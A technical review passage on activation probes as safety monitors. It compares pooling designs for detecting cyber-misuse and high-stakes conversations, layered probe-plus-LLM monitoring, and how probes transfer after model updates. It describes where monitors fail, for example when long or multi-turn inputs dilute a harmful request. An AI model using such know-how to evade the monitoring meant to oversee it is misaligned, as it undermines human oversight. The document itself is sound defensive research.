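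A max probe avoids this dilution, but it is more likely to raise a false alarm on a longer text. Suppose each token in a harmless text independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold. The probe then flags 0.1% of harmless texts with 100 tokens, 9.5% of those with 10,000 and nearly all of those with a million. In practice, neighbouring tokens have correlated scores, so the false alarm rate rises more slowly with length, but a threshold that suits short texts can still be too low for long ones.

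An attention probe's average also becomes more diluted as the text gets longer. In the earlier example, an advantage of 5 in q·h gave one token 60% of the weight in a 100-token text. The same advantage gives it 1.5% of the weight among 10,000 tokens and 0.015% among a million. To keep 60%, the advantage would have to rise to 9.6 for 10,000 tokens and 14.2 for a million. Training on short texts does little to produce such large advantages.

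### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues compared six ways of pooling. They wanted to detect conversations in which a model's response could contribute to serious harm, such as those about medical emergencies. They trained the probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, using about 8,000 short texts that GPT-4o wrote in four languages and several tones.

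GPT-4o's first attempts relied too much on particular words to convey high or low stakes. The researchers therefore had it first invent pairs of situations, then write similar messages for both. They also removed texts that a simple classifier could label from words such as "trivial".

The test data came from six datasets from other sources, including medical notes, posts about mental health and conversations in which a model uses tools. None of the texts was longer than about 4,000 tokens. The attention probe did best on the development data, and an average weighted by the probe's own scores was slightly ahead on the test data. The plain mean was close behind both. Taking the maximum over single tokens or a sliding window usually did worse, probably because the stakes tend to depend on the whole conversation.

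A probe on the last token consistently performed poorly. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found in *Latent Undertow* that probes that read many positions also withstand ordinary typing errors better than probes that read one, although the advantage is less consistent when errors occur throughout a text.

The attention probe had an average AUROC of 0.916 on the test sets. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Neither is accurate enough to block users without a further check. But the probe needs only about 16,000 operations per token, compared with about 16 billion for a monitor with 8 billion parameters. The probe's count excludes the computation that produces the activations, on the assumption that the monitored model is already running.

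Single words caused some of the probe's errors. For example, it flagged a harmless message about fetching a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not the same message without the word "emergency". Adding 32 labelled examples from the new datasets to the training data improved the probes, and with enough such examples they outperformed the best prompted language model. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may partly have learned what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes, although human annotators largely agreed with its labels.

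### From short requests to a million tokens

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger change in length. The researchers trained probes to detect when users ask Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The cyberattack requests in the training data were all under 10,000 tokens. The long test inputs combined requests with whole collections of code, and the harmless ones among these inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

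They compared the mean probe with the following designs, among others:

- The moving-average probe also uses linear scores. At each token, it takes half the new score plus half the previous average, and it reports the highest value reached.
- The attention probe passes each activation through a small MLP, then combines several attention averages, called heads, each with its own q and v.
- MultiMax also starts with an MLP, but takes the highest-scoring token for each head and adds up these maxima.
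- The windowed attention probe computes an attention average within every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest one.

They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. The table gives the error rates.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
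| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Windowed attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The designs did similarly on short attacks but differed on long ones, as expected from the arithmetic. The mean and attention probes missed most long attacks because the rest of the text diluted the harmful request. One passage in the paper attributes the attention probe's difficulty to flagging too many long inputs, but the results show that it flagged too few. The probes that take a maximum caught nearly all the long attacks but raised more false alarms, and a 20-head version of MultiMax flagged 82% of long harmless inputs. Windows probably help because averaging lowers an isolated high score, while a harmful sentence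 can fill a whole window and keep its average high.

The pooling used in training also matters. A probe trained with ordinary attention but tested with maxima flagged 44% of long harmless inputs. Another, trained with windows and also tested with maxima, flagged 1.9%, although its results varied more between training runs.

Kramár and colleagues ranked the designs by combining error rates from nine test sets. Their stated weights are 50 for each false-alarm rate on ordinary inputs, 5 for each rate of missed attacks and 2 for each false-alarm rate on harmless questions about security. But the overall errors they report match a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not 5. With a weight of 2, the mean probe has a lower error than the moving-average probe (6.2% against 8.6%), but with a weight of 5 it would have a higher one (12.3% against 8.5%). Whether averages or maxima are better can therefore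 depend on how missed attacks are weighted against false alarms. The windowed attention probe has a much lower error than both with either weight.

The mean probe may also have been poorly trained. On a selection of the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues' study, the linear probe that Kramár and colleagues trained had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.95 for ordinary logistic regression. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings chosen for larger probes. But poor training is unlikely to explain the mean probe's failure on long inputs, because the attention probe failed there too.

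Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The search started from an attention probe and arrived at designs similar to MultiMax. The best one had an overall error of 2.5%, about the same as windowed attention at 2.6%. AlphaEvolve used long inputs to score candidates, which gave this design some help that the others didn't have.

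### What the training data contributed

Adding long inputs to the training data fixed most of the attention probe's problem without changing how it pools tokens. A better pooling rule can replace some of this data, and Kramár and colleagues prefer that approach because training on long inputs cost 22 times as much. The activations for million-token texts did not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the researchers had to keep loading them during training.

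The windowed probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, and the attention probe trained on long inputs missed 29%. The training set contained only 41 attacks of this kind. All the monitors, including the language models, also had trouble with attacks that an adversary had disguised. Google has since used probes based on this work in its products, but Kramár and colleagues do not claim that the probes withstand attackers who adapt to them.

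The choice of probe design affected error more than the random start of training did. Choosing the random start that did best on validation data lowered the overall error by a median of 0.3 percentage points, while the typical errors of the best design and the mean probe differed by about 4 points.

### A probe with memory

A monitor for an AI agent needs to locate the harmful part of a conversation, so that the system can interrupt the agent there and let harmless replies through. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for this purpose in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. The probe is recurrent, meaning that it updates a memory at every token, and it monitors Beam, a large model from their company, Reflection AI.

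The probe reads one layer and reduces its 5,120 coordinates to 64 features with a small nonlinear layer. It then updates a memory m of 128 numbers:

mₜ = (1 − gₜ) mₜ₋₁ + gₜ cₜ

Here c is a candidate for the new memory, and the gate g sets how much of the old memory to replace. The probe computes both from the current token's features, and g has a separate value between 0 and 1 for each number in the memory. This design is called a minGRU. A final linear layer turns the memory into a score. The probe has about 350,000 weights, most of them in the first layer.

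The moving-average probe resembles a minGRU whose gate is always 0.5, so a token's influence falls to about 0.1% of its original value after ten more tokens. A learned gate can change with the text, and if it stays at 0.001 during routine code, the memory keeps 37% of its content after 1,000 tokens. The activations already contain some information about earlier text, so it was not obvious that a probe would benefit from its own memory.

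Alfano and colleagues trained monitors on 52,387 conversations with a median length of 18,600 tokens. A language model divided the conversations into about a million chunks, such as a request, an action or an explanation, and labelled each chunk as harmful or harmless. Alfano and colleagues set each monitor's thresholds so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations.

The table compares some of the monitors on test data. The first two columns give the area under the curve up to a false-positive rate of 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last two give the results at the chosen thresholds.

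| Monitor | Area, chunks | Area, conversations | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent probe | 0.884 | 0.950 | 93.1% | 10.8% |
| Full attention | 0.871 | 0.951 | 95.5% | 16.0% |
| MLP on each token | 0.835 | 0.939 | 83.3% | 8.7% |
| Attention probe | 0.786 | 0.930 | 88.4% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K3 with a prompt | 0.781 | 0.910 | 72.7% | 7.2% |

The attention probe uses the same learned vector q at every token, as in the earlier formula. Full attention calculates a new vector for each token, which takes much more computation. Two other probes with memory scored close to the recurrent probe.

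The recurrent probe's main advantage was in locating harm within a conversation. The fixed attention probe was the weakest at this, probably because it averages over everything so far. An early harmful request can keep its score high during a later refusal, and a harmful step late in a long conversation has little effect on the average. The probes differed little at flagging whole conversations. The recurrent probe caught 94.1% of harmful conversations with a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and the MLP caught 92.7% with a rate of 5.3%.

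The recurrent probe caught more harmful chunks than Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, partly because it flagged more chunks overall. The comparison is also uneven because the probes learned from labels produced by many language-model calls per chunk, while Kimi K3 had a single call and no training on those labels. Most of the recurrent probe's false alarms on chunks were in harmful conversations, where it flagged 21% of harmless chunks, compared with 0.8% in harmless conversations. When the researchers inspected some of these false alarms, many seemed to contain harm that the labels had missed.

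The labels affected localisation more than the probe design did. Alfano and colleagues trained pairs of recurrent probes that differed only in whether the labels were for chunks or whole conversations. In one pair, the area under the curve for locating harmful requests was 0.900 with chunk labels and 0.641 with conversation labels. Conversation labels did slightly better for flagging whole conversations, at 0.958 compared with 0.947 for chunk labels. Chunk labels are worth collecting mainly when the monitor has to act on a particular step.

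A stricter test of false alarms used 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, some with about a million tokens. The recurrent probe flagged 0.56% of them, the MLP 0.65% and the attention probe 1.62%. Language models that judged whole sessions flagged at most 0.09%. Harmful conversations were harder to catch in real deployment data than in synthetic data. At the stricter of two thresholds, the recurrent probe caught 92% of the synthetic ones but 73% of those from deployment.

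### Probes as a first stage

Probes take little compute but raise too many false alarms, so companies often use them to choose which conversations a language model should examine. Suppose a probe flags 5% of harmless conversations and the language model clears 99% of those flagged. The final false-positive rate is then 0.05%, and the language model reads only about 5% of the traffic.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) proposed the moving-average probe and found that linear probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) explains that more false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it passes suspicious exchanges to a second classifier instead of refusing them, so users see no effect if the second classifier clears them. Together with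 other improvements, this reduced the computation required by a factor of 5.4 at similar robustness. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar system for internal use, with probes first, then a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

Another arrangement sends only uncertain cases to the language model. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score, accepted the probe's classification when the score fell outside them, and sent the remaining inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of inputs sent on, the combination had a lower error than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging the two monitors' scores on uncertain cases helped even when the language model was worse than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

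Running a probe slows generation slightly. Alfano and colleagues held back each generated token until the probe had scored it. With 64 users at once and the probe sharing the four processors that ran Beam, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth processor cut the loss to 0.6%, but output per processor was then about 20% lower than without monitoring.

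Attention probes can also score a growing conversation with the same amount of work for each new token. For each head, the system stores two running sums, one of exp(q·h) × (v·h) and one of exp(q·h). When a token arrives, the system adds its terms to both sums and divides the first by the second to get the head's output.

### When learned pooling is worth it

A mean probe is a reasonable choice when the evidence is spread over the whole text, the texts are about as long as those in training, and labels are scarce. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, the mean probe did best with small training sets. With more data, the attention probe overtook it but ended up only slightly better. An attention probe has more to learn, so a few hundred examples may not be enough.

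Attention can help even when text length doesn't change between training and testing. On the selection of 113 tasks, where training and test texts came from the same sources, Kramár and colleagues' attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.95 for logistic regression on the last token. Using windows and maxima brought no further gain. The attention probe also included an MLP, so its advantage may not come entirely from the pooling.

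Averaging over all tokens is a poor choice when a short harmful passage can appear anywhere in a long conversation, because the harmless text dilutes the signal. If long training texts are too expensive, windowed attention is the best-supported option because it limits this dilution without relying on single tokens. If long training texts are available, a simpler design may flag whole conversations nearly as well, as the MLP did in Alfano and colleagues' tests.

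Memory is most useful when a monitor has to find the harmful step and there is a lot of labelled data. With 10,000 labelled chunks, the recurrent probe and the MLP were about equally good at locating harm, and the recurrent probe did better only with more data. On isolated requests, which have no earlier conversation to remember, the recurrent probe scored 0.867, the MLP 0.866 and the attention probe 0.873 on area under the ROC curve up to a 10% false-positive rate.

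Whatever the pooling rule, the threshold needs testing on harmless conversations as long as those the monitor will process in use. On short texts, the mean probe and MultiMax missed similar shares of attacks, and neither flagged much more than 1% of ordinary inputs. But on long inputs, the mean probe missed nearly every attack, and MultiMax flagged one harmless input in 13.

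## Probes carried from one model to another

Companies often update or replace their models, and a probe built for the old model may not work on the new one. Retraining the probe is easy with the original labelled texts, but these may contain private data or belong to another company.

A probe can fail on a new model either because the model doesn't represent the concept or because it represents the concept just as well but in different coordinates. Training can cause the second problem by rotating, shifting or rescaling activations, and it may then be possible to repair the probe without labels.

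### A rotation that breaks a probe

Suppose a model represents a concept c = ±1 along the first coordinate and a louder, unrelated property f = ±1 along the second, so the activation is (c, 3f). A probe with weights (1, 0) and a threshold of zero is always right. A new model represents the same two things, rotated anticlockwise by 30 degrees:

(0.87c − 1.5f, 0.5c + 2.6f)

The old probe's score is now 0.87c − 1.5f. Its sign depends only on f, so the probe is right half the time. The rotated weights (0.87, 0.5) give a score of c again. Rotating the new activations back and keeping the old probe has the same effect.

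A shift can leave the AUROC unchanged but make the old threshold useless, as in the earlier example of adding 0.5 to every score. Rescaling some coordinates more than others changes how much each one contributes to the score.

Finding the rotation doesn't require labels. One runs the same texts through both models, subtracts each model's mean activation, and chooses the rotation R that minimises

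Σ ‖yᵢ − R xᵢ‖²

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the old and new activations for text i. This method is called orthogonal Procrustes, and it has a closed-form solution.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that an exact linear map between two models' final activations exists in an idealised case. Suppose the models have the same width and give identical output scores for every text. Let U and U′ be the matrices that turn their final activations h and h′ into these scores, so that U′h′ = Uh. If both matrices have full rank and the activations span the whole space, then h′ = Mh for a single invertible matrix M. A probe with weights w on the first model becomes (M⁻¹)ᵀw on the second and gives each text the same score as the original probe.

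Real models have different outputs, and the proof covers only the last layer. When Lee and Kondor fitted a linear map from a Qwen model to a Mistral model, a toxicity probe's AUROC fell only from 0.98 to 0.93, but a jailbreak probe's fell from 0.97 to 0.67.

### Why sparse probes suffer more

A small rotation can harm a sparse probe more than a dense one if many coordinates carry the concept. Suppose 100 coordinates all equal c, which is 1 or −1, and a 10-degree rotation mixes each of them with a different unrelated coordinate that is randomly 10 or −10. Each of the 100 then becomes 0.98c ± 1.74. A 1-sparse probe on any one of them is right half the time. A dense probe that averages all 100 gets 0.98c plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.17, so it is almost always right. The dense probe would lose this advantage if the same unrelated property were mixed into all 100 coordinates.

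Sparse probes are also harder to repair. In the two-dimensional example, the original probe used one coordinate, but the repaired one needs two. With 4,096 coordinates, a rotated 1-sparse probe will usually need all of them. Ridge regression doesn't have this problem because rotation doesn't affect it.

Lee and Kondor showed this with probes that use squares and products of 64 coordinates. They applied random linear changes of coordinates that were much larger than a small rotation. A full probe carried through the change gave the same scores up to rounding error, but a sparse probe restricted to the 50 terms it had used before had an average R² of −18.3.

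Using neurons avoids arbitrary rotations, but it doesn't help with separately trained models, because neuron 500 in one has no particular relation to neuron 500 in another.

### Fine-tuned and distilled models

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested unchanged probes on two small chat models after routine updates. Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that learns small corrections to the weight matrices, did so in 43%. Across all the updates, drops this large occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in 8% for probes that distinguish dangerous requests from safe ones that sound dangerous.

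The updated models had mostly kept the concepts. New probes trained on them recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also used unlabelled texts to fit linear maps from the updated activations to the original ones. These maps repaired all 111 probes that needed it. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost performance or its AUROC rose above 0.70. Probes for personal information returned to about their original AUROC of 0.855.

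Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, studied larger changes. The experiment started from four base models and tested two successors of each, the developer's chat version and a distilled model. DeepSeek had made the distilled models by fine-tuning the base models on 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1.

The probes had to detect unsafe prompts in XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that use similar alarming words. For example, one prompt asks how to kill a person and another how to kill a Python process. Tsatsos averaged the activations of each prompt's last eight tokens, standardised them and fitted a logistic regression. The test prompts were of kinds left out of training. Tsatsos then applied the same weights and standardisation to the successor models' activations.

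Tsatsos measured rotation as the angle between the two models' difference-of-means directions, each computed between unsafe and safe prompts. Tsatsos first divided both models' coordinates by the base model's standard deviations, because otherwise a few coordinates with extreme values dominated the angle.

| Successor | Angle | Old probe on base model | Old probe on successor | New probe on successor |
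|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
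| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The old probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.027 on the successors, with no clear relation to the angle. But new probes scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the old ones on every successor. The transfer therefore did make the old probes less effective, but the loss is hard to see because the successors separate the two classes slightly better than the base models do.

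A rotation of 30 degrees may reduce a probe's performance only slightly. If the two classes form round Gaussian clouds of equal size, a probe at an angle θ to the new direction keeps cos θ of the separation between them. At 30 degrees this is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.90. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, compared with the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights, where it cannot affect the score. This explanation is tentative because the chat models did not show the same pattern.

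In the two-dimensional example, a 30-degree rotation made the probe fail because it added an unrelated property with large variance to the score. The angle alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe will transfer, as is the ordinary cosine similarity between truth probes. The rotation was also not specific to safety, since distillation rotated directions for unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", by similar amounts.

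The thresholds were less stable than the AUROC. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, taken from another dataset, on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. The concept may partly explain the good transfer, since Duan's most stable probes were also trained on XSTest.

### A probe made of ten activations

In *Probing by Analogy*, Leask and Al Moubayed rewrite a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations, while maintaining its performance:

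w = a₁x₁ + … + a₁₀x₁₀

A ridge probe is already a weighted sum of its training activations, but the sum may include thousands of them. With only ten, a person can read the texts and see which ones push the score up or down. If the texts with positive weights were all about cities and those with negative weights all about animals, the reader would suspect that a truth probe was detecting topic. However, a different ten texts might give nearly the same direction.

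This form also suggests transferring a probe by running the same texts through the new model and combining their activations with the same weights. In the two-dimensional example, take two texts that both have f = 1 but differ in c. Their activations in the old model are (1, 3) and (−1, 3), and their difference, (2, 0), is the old probe's direction. In the rotated model, their activations are (−0.63, 3.10) and (−2.37, 2.10), and their difference, (1.73, 1), is the repaired probe's direction. A shift applied to all activations would cancel in the subtraction. Uneven rescaling would need a further correction, such as LDA's division by the covariance.

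Leask and Al Moubayed's probes are unaffected by any affine transformation, such as a rotation, shift or rescaling. They found that such transformations partly explain why some probes transfer poorly from a base model to its fine-tuned version. This is consistent with Duan's successful repairs, but changes that no linear map can undo may also contribute.

### Angles to anchor texts

Separately trained models may have different numbers of coordinates, so an ordinary probe often can't be applied to another model at all. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, replace the coordinates with angles to a fixed set of anchor texts. For a text x and an anchor a, the angle is

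arccos( h(x)·h(a) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(a)‖) )

With 300 anchors, each text has 300 angles in every model, and a linear probe takes these as input. Rotating all the activations or multiplying them by the same positive number doesn't change the angles, but shifting or unevenly rescaling them does. The main version joins the activations from all layers into one vector before computing the angles, so there is no need to match layers between models.

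Bakker and Louizos tested probes on three predictions: the correct answer to a trivia question, whether a safety classifier would call a model's response unsafe, and whether a partly written maths solution would turn out correct. For each new model, they chose the probe that had worked best across the other models, without using any labels from the new model. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchor probe, same model | Anchor probe, new model |
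|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Trivia, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Trivia, SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Unsafe responses, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe responses, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Maths solutions | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Using the angles lost little information within a model and sometimes helped, but they were essential for moving probes between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and depth, so ordinary probes can be swapped between them, but the swapped probes averaged 0.497 at detecting unsafe responses. Anchor probes scored between 0.82 and 0.90 in three of the four cases and 0.43 in the other.

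Some transfers failed even though the new model contained the information. For maths solutions, transferred probes scored 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model scored 0.79. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports a similar gap for probes that predict which steps of a model's reasoning matter. On one dataset, they were 77% to 81% accurate within a model but only 50% to 69% accurate on aligned activations from another. The paper concludes that models encode importance differently, although poor alignment could also lower the transfer scores.

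To detect unsafe responses, Bakker and Louizos computed anchor angles at every token and pooled them with either a plain mean or learned attention. Attention did worse on both datasets, whether the probe was used on the same model or carried to another. Unsafe responses were rare, and giving the two classes equal weight in training narrowed the gap but did not close it. On ordinary activations, attention and the mean had similar AUROCs, so the problem seems specific to combining attention with anchor angles, though the cause is unknown.

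### Separating the probe from its coordinates

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) varied the probe and the coordinates separately. They used 600 unlabelled sentences to fit a Procrustes rotation between models, then carried over several kinds of probe. The table gives AUROCs for 12 pairs of models from the Qwen and Gemma families. The LDA probe has almost no shrinkage, and the logistic probe's penalty was tuned on the original model.

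| Dataset | Difference of means, same model | Difference of means, new model | LDA, same model | LDA, new model | Logistic regression, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.965 | 0.940 | 0.978 |
| XSTest | 0.976 | 0.970 | 0.916 | 0.866 | 0.911 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.873 | 0.824 | 0.853 | 0.602 | 0.802 |
| MATH-500 | 0.787 | 0.776 | 0.736 | 0.608 | 0.705 |

The difference of means transferred best or tied for best on every dataset. Directions in which activations vary a lot match better between models than directions in which they vary little. LDA and logistic regression with a weak penalty give extra weight to low-variance directions, which can help on the original model and hurt on a new one. On TruthfulQA, moving from a strongly shrunk LDA to the difference of means lowered the AUROC on the original model from 0.932 to 0.873 but raised it on new models from 0.813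 to 0.824. Tuning the penalty on the original model therefore tends to make it too weak for transfer.

The choice of coordinates affected the AUROC more than the choice of probe. With a rotation, changing from logistic regression to the difference of means added 0.054 to the AUROC over all 30 pairs of six models. Replacing Bakker and Louizos's anchor angles with a rotation added 0.11 for logistic regression and 0.19 for the difference of means. The comparison may understate how well the angles work, because Alpman and Altun's default anchors were neutral sentences, whereas Bakker and Louizos took theirs from each task's training texts.

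Ridge regression and neural networks, which are more flexible than a rotation, predicted one model's activations from the other's more accurately, but probes transferred less well through them. Ridge shrinks low-variance directions, which may carry part of the concept, while a rotation preserves lengths and angles. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) found the same trade-off when mapping between models trained separately on different languages. A rotation raised the share of sentences matched to their counterparts from 0.2% to 88.7%, and more flexible maps had smaller errors but matched fewer sentences.

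Bakker and Louizos's other experiments also show that coordinates matter. An MLP probe on anchor angles had AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.63 on new models when the angles were standardised with the old model's statistics. Using statistics from the new model's anchor texts raised these to 0.77 and 0.78 without changing the probe's weights. For a linear probe, the same correction changed the AUROC by only about 0.01.

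In another test, they fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests. Ordinary XSTest probes lost 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC, more than Tsatsos's results would suggest, while anchor probes that combined six layers lost at most 0.04. But on the larger model, single-layer anchor probes lost more than ordinary probes. The angles alone therefore can't explain the improvement, and combining layers probably contributed.

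A better probe or better coordinates cannot help when the label itself differs between models. Alpman and Altun trained probes to predict whether a model would change its answer to match a user's bias. The AUROC of the difference-of-means probe fell from 0.78 to 0.71 on new models. On prompts where the user's bias opposed the model's answer, nearly all of the drop occurred because different models changed their answers on different prompts.
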